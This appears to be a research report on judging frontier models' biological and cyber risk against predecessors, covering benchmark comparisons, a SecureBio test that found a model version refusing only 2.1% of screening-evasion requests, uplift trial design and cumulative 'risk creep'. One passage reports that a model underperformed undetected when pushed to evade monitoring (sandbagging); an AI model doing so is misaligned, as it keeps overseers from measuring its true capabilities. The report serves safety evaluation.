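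A model's skills can also improve without raising its scores on written questions. GPT-6 Astra did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on SecureBio's test of knowledge about human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%) and worse on its test of rare biological expertise (61.6% against 67.6%). But on ReproBAIT, where a model has to rebuild published AI tools for biology from the scientific papers, the helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra reached 83% of the published performance, up from 69%. GPT-6 Astra was also the first model SecureBio tested that completed a protein design task within the time and computing limits.

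Extra training in one field is another reason not to rely on a general model's results. OpenAI reran the biology tests when it introduced a life-science model in October 2026 (*GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum*, 2026).

### When the predecessor was already over the threshold

Developers also often use the comparison to justify safeguards. If a developer already treats the predecessor as over a threshold, it can do the same for the new model and apply the same safeguards, without proving that the new model is dangerous.

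OpenAI has done this in biology since ChatGPT agent. It had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated the model as High as a precaution. The next month, it treated GPT-5 as High "similarly to ChatGPT agent". A year later, OpenAI still called the classification precautionary for GPT-6 Astra and said that laboratory trials with people might change it.

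Concluding that a new model is still above a threshold takes less evidence than concluding that it is still below, because a mistake is less serious. If a developer wrongly decides that the model is still below, it may release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. If it wrongly decides that the model is still above, the main harm is that it blocks some legitimate research, though this can continue for years if nobody rechecks the original classification.

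A developer that reuses a predecessor's safeguards still needs to test whether the new model reaches the next capability threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model released with two sets of safeguards, describes both steps. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon, which is CB-2. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. In cybersecurity, Anthropic reported that the model performed as well as or better than Mythos 5, and it chose a wider safety margin.

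"The same safeguards" can be ambiguous because a developer may change a model's safeguards after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Anyone comparing a later model with Fable 5 needs to know whether the comparison uses the safeguards from before or after that change.

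### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent assessment in which SecureBio tested capability and safeguards separately. SecureBio got access on October 26 and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. It received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13.

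OpenAI's released models have two layers of biological safeguards. The model itself is trained to refuse harmful requests, and separate classifiers can block a conversation. SecureBio tested versions of the same underlying model with both layers, versions without the classifiers, and an unreleased "railfree" (helpful-only) version with neither layer.

SecureBio found "mixed changes" from earlier models, with no distinct step up in biological capability. The table adds scores from OpenAI's September system card for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Scores on the first five tests exclude refused questions.

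| SecureBio test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Below 57.8% | 57.8% | About 61% |
| The same test, revised to prevent shortcuts | Below 57.7% | 57.7% | About 61% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 66.5% | 65.9% | Slightly higher |
| World-Class Biology | 67.6% | 61.6% | Lower |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Not given | Not given | Lower than before |
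| ReproBAIT, railfree | 69% on average | 83% on average | 77.9% to 106.6%, depending on the task |
| Advanced Screening Evasion, railfree | 72.6% | 72.8% | 69.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's clearest gain over GPT-6 Astra was about 3 points on the virology test. But four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with the same underlying model scored between about 59% and 62% on that test, so a 3-point gain is too small to be convincing on its own. The similar gain on the revised test is some evidence that the improvement is real and doesn't come from shortcuts.

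The ReproBAIT results are harder to compare, because GPT-6.2 Astra's result is a range and the others are averages. Its average could be anywhere within that range, so it may have been higher or lower than the predecessor's 83%. On some tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra did better than the published tools it was meant to reproduce.

GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity results are an example of a distinct step up from a predecessor. OpenAI had described GPT-5.6 as a meaningful advance in cybersecurity that remained below the highest level of the company's framework, which GPT-6 Astra reached about two months later. On FrontierCyber, a test of attacks on real software and hardware by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On an internal OpenAI test of 22 targets, it succeeded on 10, compared with one for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6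 Astra* also reports that the model exploited several previously unknown flaws that its predecessor had not found. This improvement is much more convincing than a gain of a few points on one biology test because it appears in several unsaturated tests from different testers.

### The version that rarely refused

SecureBio's most important finding about GPT-6.2 Astra was that the first version without classifiers refused only 2.1% of requests on the screening-evasion test. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

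| Version | Model's own refusals | Separate classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra | In place | Off | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, first version | In place | Off | 2.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, updated version | In place | Off | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, three production versions | In place | On | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, railfree | Removed | Off | 0% |

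Capability on this test, as measured by the railfree scores, fell by 3 points from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, but the help someone could get with the classifiers off rose sharply. If refusals were equally likely on every request, the expected score for the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra would be (1 − 0.021) × 69.8, or about 68%, compared with zero for GPT-6 Astra. This probably overstates the problem, because GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced the dangerous part of a request with something harmless before helping. SecureBio warns that such help could still carry over to the dangerous version.

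Tests of only the production versions would have missed all of this, because the classifiers blocked every request and kept the refusal rate at 100% throughout. A 100% refusal rate is also a saturated result, and it can hide the loss of one layer of protection while another layer still works. The model's own refusals matter when an attacker gets past the classifiers or a developer turns the classifiers off for approved users.

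An evaluator can measure the change in capability separately by comparing helpful-only versions of the new model and its predecessor, and the change in protection by comparing refusals with each layer of safeguards tested on its own. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) illustrates the distinction with two products that are the same underlying model. Mythos is available only to approved organizations, and any difference in the dangerous help the two provide comes from their safeguards.

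Protection can also improve while capability changes little. In OpenAI's own tests of refusals without classifiers, GPT-6 Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biological requests, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused harmless requests slightly more often. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, an outside evaluation, found that the earlier model refused 66% of high-risk biology questions, while the best models refused more than 90%.

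### What OpenAI compared for GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) classifies the model as High for biology and Critical for cybersecurity, the same as GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that scores fell slightly on the tests for High biological capability and rose slightly overall on the tests for Critical. SecureBio's results were also mixed.

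Mowshowitz is cautious about the scores because OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognizes when it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test could deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. There is no evidence that this happened in the biology tests. But when OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, the model managed to underperform undetected. A small fall in scores is therefore not strong evidence that the model is less capable.

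OpenAI also looked for skills that its older tests might miss. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three new tests:

- Bio-Probe asks the model to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. With so few results, it could reliably show only a large difference between two models.
- EUREKA-Bench asks the model to invent methods for prediction problems in biology, and grades accuracy and novelty separately.
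- A simulation by Sequitur Research tests how much laboratory work the model can carry out alone, using harmless organisms. OpenAI has no threshold for this test yet, so the result can't place GPT-6.2 Astra above or below one, but it can serve as a reference point for later models.

In a separate exercise, two experts in pandemic science used a version of the model without guardrails to seek ideas for new biological threats. They concluded that the model struggled to combine known concepts into novel ones. The pilot was small, but it is useful evidence about Critical capability because it doesn't depend on how the previous model scored.

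### Signs that a full new evaluation is due

A developer can't repeat every expert exercise and human trial for each minor update. Running a few unsaturated tests on helpful-only versions of both models, and checking each layer of safeguards, is a reasonable minimum. These results or changes call for more:

- The new model uses up a large part of the remaining margin on any important test, even if its average score is flat.
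- Either model is near the ceiling of a test that the conclusion depends on.
- Different tests disagree, especially if knowledge is flat but performance on long practical tasks has improved.
- The new model has tools, access to data or specialized training that its predecessor lacked.
- The developer has changed the threshold, or has found a flaw in the tests behind the original finding.
- Refusals have fallen sharply at any layer. This calls for new safeguard tests, though not necessarily new capability tests.
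- The predecessor never had a full evaluation, only a comparison with the model before it.

Early results can justify a new evaluation before anyone knows how capable the model is. After only a few days of internal results, OpenAI warned that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and a fuller evaluation later confirmed it. The European Union's code of practice also sets its own conditions for treating a new model as similarly safe to an earlier one.

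Tse and colleagues recommend more conservative triggers for capability testing of open-weight models, because the developer can't replace a faulty version after release the way OpenAI replaced the version that rarely refused.

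## Human trials with an existing model in the control arm

SecureBio compared GPT-6.2 Astra with its predecessor by testing the models alone, and people may gain more or less from a new model than its scores suggest. In the trial described in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't making full use of the models' abilities.

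A randomized trial can measure how much people gain from a new model over an existing one if some participants have the existing model and others have both. Few researchers have run such a trial. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials. The control groups they described had anything from basic internet search to help from human experts, and the interviewees considered choosing the control one of the main difficulties.

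### The three arms

In the running example, researchers would randomly assign people to one of three arms:

- Internet only, where 20% succeed.
- Existing model, where people have the internet and the open-weight model that is already available, and 35% succeed.
- New model, where people have the internet, the existing model and the new one, and 45% succeed.

Each pair of arms answers a different question:

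| Comparison | What it estimates | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Existing model minus internet only | What the existing model adds to the internet | 15 points |
| New model minus existing model | What the release adds for people who already have the existing model | 10 points |
| New model minus internet only | What the two models add together | 25 points |

People in the new-model arm keep the existing model, as anyone who had downloaded it would. If the researchers took it away, that arm's success rate would fall to 43%, and the trial would measure the effect of replacing the existing model with the new one instead of adding the new one to it.

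A developer interested only in the effect of its own release still needs the internet-only arm, even though dropping it would save money. Without that arm, a tie between the other two would be very hard to interpret. If 6% of people succeed in both, the task may be too hard for either model to help, and if 90% succeed in both, it may be so easy that nobody needs a model. In either case, the trial could miss a real difference between the models. The internet-only arm shows whether the models made any difference at all, much as a placebo group does in a trial that compares two drugs.

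Some capability thresholds also require a comparison without recent AI. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured biological uplift relative to the tools available in 2023. A trial without an internet-only arm would provide no evidence about whether a model meets that threshold.

Researchers comparing two models can hide which one a participant is using by giving everyone the same plain interface. This is an advantage over comparing a model with the internet, where participants know whether they have an AI model. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees worried that people's expectations of AI could affect how well they do. People in the existing-model arm could have two chat windows that both run the existing model, while people in the new-model arm have one window for the existing model and one for the new model. Some participants might still recognize a model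 by its style.

### How many participants it takes

The standard formula for comparing two success rates, p₁ and p₂, is:

People per arm = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value of z₁ depends on the significance level, the chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The value of z₂ depends on the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, and is 0.84 for 80% power. The square of their sum is then about 7.85.

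Comparing the new-model arm with the internet-only arm requires 7.85 × (0.2475 + 0.16) / 0.25², or about 52 people per arm. Comparing it with the existing-model arm requires 7.85 × (0.2475 + 0.2275) / 0.10², or about 373 people per arm.

| Comparison | True success rates | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| New model and internet only | 45% and 20% | 52 |
| Existing model and internet only | 35% and 20% | 136 |
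| New model and existing model | 45% and 35% | 373 |
| The same, if the new-model arm loses the existing model | 43% and 35% | 580 |

The number of participants a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the difference it is meant to detect. For that reason alone, detecting an uplift of 10 points takes about six times as many people as detecting one of 25. A better existing model leaves a smaller difference to detect, so measuring what the new model adds takes more people.

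The arms don't have to be the same size. With 373 people in each of the two AI arms, 71 in the internet-only arm would be enough to give all three comparisons at least 80% power, for a total of 817 people. Each comparison adds a chance of a false positive, so the researchers should name the most important comparison before they start.

A trial with 817 participants would be large for this field. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes an eight-week laboratory trial that the research group Active Site ran with 153 people. According to METR (2026), that trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. At the same rate of about $12,400 per participant, a trial with 817 people would cost about $10 million, though it might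 cost less because some costs are fixed. METR suggests that AI companies could pool their money for such trials.

Comparing the results of two separate trials would take more people than a direct comparison. One trial would test the existing model against the internet, and a later one would test all the tools against the internet. Subtracting the first uplift from the second estimates what the new model adds, but this estimate combines the random error of four groups instead of two. It therefore takes about 624 people per group, or nearly 2,500 in total, compared with a total of 746 for a direct comparison.

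### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a developer recruits 52 people per arm, enough to compare the new model with the internet, and uses the same trial to compare it with the existing model. If the new model adds 10 points over the existing one, the trial has only about an 18% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. About four times out of five, the developer could truthfully report "no significant difference" between the models.

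A statistically insignificant result from this trial should not be taken as reassurance. If the trial measured a difference of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −9 to 29 points, which is compatible with the new model having no effect and with it nearly doubling the success rate. A smaller trial is even less likely to find a difference, so treating such a result as proof of safety would reward developers for recruiting as few people as possible.

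Non-inferiority testing takes its name from medicine, where researchers use it to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. Here, "worse" means that more people succeed at the harmful task. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest increase they would accept. They then reverse the usual burden of proof by assuming that the increase with the new model exceeds the margin, and they reject that assumption only if the upper limit on the estimated increase is below the margin.

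The formula is similar, except that the denominator is now the gap between the margin and the true increase:

People per arm = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (margin − true increase)²

Only an increase matters, so the test is one-sided, and z₁ is 1.645 at the 5% level. With 80% power, the squared sum is about 6.18. If the true success rate is 35% in both arms and the margin is 10 points, the trial needs 6.18 × (0.2275 + 0.2275) / 0.10², or about 280 people per arm. Many medical trials use a stricter one-sided level of 2.5%, which raises the number to about 358.

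Suppose a trial has 282 people per arm and 35% succeed in each. The upper limit on the increase is 6.6 points, which is below 10, so the new model passes. If 39% succeed in the new-model arm instead, the upper limit is 10.7 points and the model fails. But the 4-point difference isn't statistically significant, so the trial was too small to show either that the new model adds anything or that it adds less than 10 points.

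The test becomes much more demanding with a tighter margin or a new model that is slightly better:

| True rate, existing model | True rate, new model | Margin | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 35% | 10 points | 282 |
| 35% | 35% | 5 points | 1,126 |
| 35% | 40% | 10 points | 1,157 |

The margin also has to suit the task. In the Active Site trial, 4 of 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 with the internet only (6.6%). A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95% interval for the difference from about 10 points lower with AI to 7 points higher. AI access would have passed a test with a 10-point margin, but passing would mean very little, because a 10-point increase from 6.6% is two and a half times as many successes. Expressed as a ratio, the same data are compatible with anything from a quarter as many successes to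 2.6 times as many. When few people succeed, it is better to set the margin as a ratio or use a much smaller one in points.

### Trials with more than one model

The best-known trial to give separate groups different models is in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic published in May 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

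| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

The group with Opus 4 scored 21 points higher than the group with Sonnet 4. Part of this lead may be because the Sonnet 4 group used an early version that Anthropic considered probably less capable than the final one. The scores are also marks for a written plan, not success rates. Every participant made critical errors, so the trial can't show how much either model would raise the chance of a plan that works.

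Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 together, so neither was the other's predecessor. Anthropic could compare generations using results from an earlier round with Claude Sonnet 3.7. Under Deloitte's updated grading scheme, that model's ratio was 1.53, compared with 1.70 for Sonnet 4. The groups were small and the rounds were separate, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The decision depended on the comparison with the internet. Anthropic had judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but close enough that Anthropic could not rule out needing stronger protections. The ratio would have been only about 1.65 if measured against Sonnet 3.7, which would have looked much less worrying.

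The trial closest to the three-arm design is in the Claude Mythos Preview system card. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had 16 working hours to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic also had the model write five protocols on its own. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

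| Group | Size | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | – | 4.0 |

Anthropic reported that people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group, but only better "on average" than people with Opus 4.6. Groups of 10 and 12 have 80% power to detect a difference between the models only if it is at least 1.2 standard deviations, which would be a very large effect. One standard deviation is roughly how far a typical participant falls from the group's average. The best protocol in each group had two critical failures, so the two models may have been closer for the most skilled users than the averages suggest.

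People made one more critical failure with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, but this doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was less helpful. The Opus 4.5 group was in a different trial, which had its own control group of 11 and gave participants an extra day to finish. A new model and an existing one need to be in the same trial for a fair comparison. Anthropic described only the Mythos Preview version as helpful-only, so if Opus 4.6 refused some requests, its safeguards account for part of the gap between the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 groups.

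Anthropic's later trials are less useful for comparing models. In June 2026, for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic gave seven chemists the model and three others only the internet. It also asked five three-person teams to plan a biological attack with the model. It did not report a group using an earlier model in either exercise. By the time of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had a policy that it might omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. For that model, it relied partly on biology experts who had tested both models and rated the new one equal to Mythos 5 or lower. Asking the same people about both models removes differences between participants, but a few experts' ratings are much weaker evidence than a trial, particularly if the experts know which model they are using.

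There is very little other evidence of this kind. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial. None of the trials described here gave a group an open-weight model as its existing tool, and nobody seems to have published one that did. A release decision would need a number like the 10-point uplift in the running example, but there is no real trial to take it from.

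### What trials against the internet teach about design

Most published trials compare AI only with the internet, but they are still useful for planning a trial that compares two models.

The Active Site researchers underestimated how hard their task was. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the main sequence, and chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of that size. Subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. About 6% of each group completed it, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

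Partial progress gave the researchers more information. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average. Combining all the tasks after the trial, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no effect and a very important one. A trial comparing two models should record progress on each step from the start, because the difference between the models will probably be smaller than the difference between having AI and not having it.

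*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. All ten attempted the same routine, harmless task, five with only the internet and five with both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model.

| Group | Succeeded on first attempt | Succeeded within two attempts |
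|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Internet and o1 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Three times as many people succeeded on the first attempt with o1 as with only the internet, but a gap at least that large would occur about half the time by chance. An expert also helped people in both groups when they got stuck, so the internet-only results don't show what novices can do by themselves.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift trials should not depend on statistical significance at all, because participants vary widely and samples are small. They would prefer detailed records of where and why people succeed or fail. This is sensible for a pilot with ten people, but much less satisfactory when a developer wants to claim that a new model adds little, because such records can't put an upper limit on the uplift.

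They also recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, since the AI can't add much if people already succeed without it. Anthropic had this problem in a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that the pilot found no evidence of uplift, but that everyone did surprisingly well, including the people with only the internet. The hardest tasks in the Active Site trial had the opposite problem and were too hard. For a comparison between two models, the task has to be one that many people fail even with the existing model but some complete with the new one. A pilot should therefore include a group using the existing model as well as an internet-only group.

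Splitting the task into separate parts makes this easier. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest letting people attempt each part even if they failed the one before. In the Active Site trial, people had to succeed at some tasks before trying others, so fewer, and perhaps more skilled, participants attempted the later tasks.

Amazon used a different design in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. One group used public tools to plan an attack on the first day and an AI model to revise the plan on the second. Two other groups worked for a single day, one with the model and one without. The study found a significant and meaningful uplift only for radiological weapons. No group revised its plan without the model, so the improvement on the second day may be partly due to the extra time.

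The same idea could work for comparing two models. Everyone would plan with the existing model on the first day, and on the second day the researchers would randomly give the new model to half of them. Each person's first plan would measure their skill, so the trial would need fewer participants. It would measure how much the new model improves an existing plan, but it could miss the benefit of having the new model from the beginning.

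### Practical faults

Participants may use a model that the researchers didn't give them. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that people in a drug trial's control group usually can't get the drug, but anyone can open a chatbot. In the Active Site trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasional AI use despite the blocks, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. In the trial of biology problems solved on a computer, the researchers could track only the models on their own platform, so they could not rule out other use.

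If a fifth of the existing-model arm secretly used the new model, that arm's success rate would rise from 35% to 37%, and the measured uplift would fall from 10 points to 8. The trial would then need about 590 people per arm instead of 373. The effect on a non-inferiority test is more worrying, because anything that makes the two groups more alike helps the new model pass, so careless supervision could make a dangerous model look safe. After the trial, researchers can ask participants whether they broke the rules, with no penalty for admitting it, and report the results with and without those who say they did.

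Dropouts cause a similar problem. Among everyone in the Active Site trial, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, a difference that was not quite significant. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. Excluding dropouts can introduce bias if the people who leave one group differ from those who leave the other. But if a new model passes a non-inferiority test only when dropouts are included, the result isn't convincing.

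Participants may have more practice with one model than the other, which can bias the comparison in either direction. They may have used the existing model for a year and the new one for an afternoon, or they may be used to one company's products. An interviewee from an AI company expected complete beginners to show little uplift at first and more after six months of learning. Everyone in the Active Site trial had four hours of training, but their use of AI still ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. A trial of new users measures what a model adds now, but before an open-weight release the developer also needs to know what it will add once people have learned to use it, since the weights will still be available.

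Refusals in only one arm distort a trial, as they do a benchmark, so both models need to be helpful-only if researchers want to measure the difference in capability. Safeguards can also change during a trial. One cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more often while the team was designing its experiment, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. Developers could prevent this by guaranteeing access to a fixed version until the trial ends. With an open-weight model, researchers can keep their own copy.

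Researchers sometimes change which models participants can use partway through a trial. The Active Site team added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 during the last weeks of its trial to keep the AI group up to date. In the computer-based trial, Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, though only 11% of participants used it. Adding models mid-trial is reasonable when the question is how much current AI helps, but it would make the result of a trial comparing two particular models impossible to interpret.

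Trials also become outdated quickly. Active Site finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026, the month Claude Opus 4.6 came out. Testing a newer model would have required recruiting new participants.

### Using old transcripts to compare newer models

Researchers can partly get around this by giving the questions participants asked the models to a newer model or an open-weight model and checking whether it gives better advice. Because every model gets identical questions, differences between participants don't add noise to the comparison.

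Researchers from SecureBio and the research organization RAND re-examined the Active Site transcripts in November 2026. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) focused on a step done entirely on a computer, choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list. The original study had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them completed the task, so most seemed to have failed because they lacked hands-on skill.

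The laboratory notebooks told a different story. Many people had ordered the right pieces along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones:

| Stage | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Ordered materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Of the 29 people who had a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded, whereas the original count implied 12 of 56 (21%). The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the most serious mistakes. The newer models also handle badly written questions much better, so Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that a new trial might find more uplift.

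If better advice had given a workable plan to all 31 people who used the wrong pieces or method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 13 more people would have completed the task. That would have raised the AI group's success rate from 16% to 32%. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan in 2025 may also have been better at laboratory work. Calculating uplift would also require applying the same corrections to the internet-only group, which must have made mistakes at this step too.

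Once a newer model answers a replayed question differently, the rest of the recorded conversation no longer applies, because the person would have asked something else. People might also ask a more capable model harder questions or trust it more, including when it is wrong. The transcripts can't show whether someone would have followed the better advice or carried it out properly.

The choice of questions can also bias the comparison. Suppose an old model and a new one each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, but their mistakes are unrelated. If the researchers replay only the 30 questions the old model got wrong, the new model will answer about 21 of them correctly and look far better. The researchers won't see that it also gets about 21 of the other 70 wrong. A fair comparison has to include the questions the old model answered well. That means a lot of reading, and METR lists finding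 the wrong advice in hundreds of pages of conversation as an unsolved problem in these trials.

Transcripts are most useful for deciding what to test next. If a newer model gives much better advice on one step and the same advice on the others, researchers can run a small trial of that step alone, with the old model in one arm and the new model added in the other.

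## How small increases add up across releases

Suppose a developer correctly finds that a new open-weight model adds little to what people can do with existing models, and releases it. The new model then becomes part of the baseline. The next developer compares its own model with this slightly higher baseline, also correctly finds a small increase, and releases that model too. Total risk grows as these steps repeat. This is called the ratchet problem, after a tool that turns in only one direction.

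### The arithmetic of small steps

Under a hypothetical rule, developers may publish the weights of any model that scores at most 3 points above the best available open-weight model on a test of some dangerous skill. The best one scores 40 at the start, and each developer uses the full 3 points.

| Model | Score | Gain over the previous model | Gain over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | – | – |
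| First release | 43 | 3 | 3 |
| Second release | 46 | 3 | 6 |
| Third release | 49 | 3 | 9 |
| Fourth release | 52 | 3 | 12 |
| Fifth release | 55 | 3 | 15 |
| Sixth release | 58 | 3 | 18 |

Every release follows the rule, but a developer that went from 40 to 58 in one release would have exceeded its limit by 15 points. The rule limits the increase in each release but doesn't limit how many releases there are or how quickly they follow one another.

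A percentage limit is worse in the long run because the increases compound. If each model is allowed to be 10% more dangerous than the last, six releases could multiply the risk by about 1.8 (1.1⁶), and twelve by about 3.1.

Measurement error makes the growth hard to notice. If each score has a 95% margin of error of 5 points, the difference between two scores has a margin of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. A single comparison then has only a 13% chance of showing that a 3-point gain is statistically significant. If the developers retest both models for each comparison, there is a 43% chance that none of the six comparisons will show a significant gain. Comparing the sixth model directly with the original would detect the 18-point gain almost every time.

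SecureBio's virology test in the gpt-oss study had 101 questions, and a test would need many more to measure small gains. For a model that gets half the questions right, a margin of error of 5 points takes about 380 questions. Detecting a 3-point gain four times out of five would take about 4,400, or fewer if both models answer the same questions.

Whether a new model passes also depends on how the rule treats uncertainty. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) says a developer with a limit on uplift can check that either its best estimate or the upper end of the confidence interval is below the limit. In the example, the stricter check would require the new model to score at least 4 points lower than the existing one, so an equally capable model would pass only 13% of the time. A very lenient rule that blocked only statistically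 significant gains would pass a model with a real gain of 6 points about 60% of the time. The paper recommends collecting more data when the interval overlaps the limit, which is sensible but expensive for a limit this tight.

### Accumulation without any mistakes

Williams and colleagues call this accumulation a "boiling frog" effect, because each company can reasonably judge its own contribution to be small while the total rises unnoticed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls it "risk creep". The Forum is an industry group whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the companies that make these comparisons have acknowledged the problem.

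In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, Chen and Alaga warn that if developers move from baselines without modern AI to ones that include the most dangerous models already available, each new model may look safe while the combined risk from all of them becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state which kind of baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

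Stating the baseline and disclosing more would make the growth easier to see but wouldn't stop it. Preparing to reduce the total could stop it, but someone first has to decide what level is unacceptable, and they can't decide that just by comparing two models.

Wallace and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their study of gpt-oss. They warned that a series of open-weight releases could reach OpenAI's "High" or "Critical" levels without any single release making a clear jump, and they recommended considering absolute risk alongside marginal risk. They partly did this by using o3, which was below High, as a reference point. A developer that copied only their comparison with other open-weight models would lose this check on absolute risk.

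### A race to the least careful developer's standard

Risk can also rise even if models don't become more capable. If one company releases a model with weak safeguards, others may decide that their stronger safeguards no longer achieve much and only put them at a competitive disadvantage. Williams and colleagues call this a "race to the bottom", in which the least responsible company effectively sets the standard for everyone. Unlike the accumulation of small steps, this can happen quickly, because a single release may prompt several companies to weaken their safeguards at once.

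Koessler and colleagues worry that two companies could each count the dangerous model they expect from the other as part of the baseline, even before either has released one. Both may then release models that neither would have released alone.

*Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a June 2026 edition of the Risky Business security newsletter, argued that progress in open-weight models had made the debate about restricting Anthropic's Claude Mythos irrelevant. This seems premature for the most difficult attacks. On AISI's simulated 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2, then the most cyber-capable open-weight model, reached only step 11 on average, whereas Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts. Anyone who uses this argument should compare the models on the relevant task, because the restricted model may still have an important advantage there even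 if open-weight models may be close to catching up in general.

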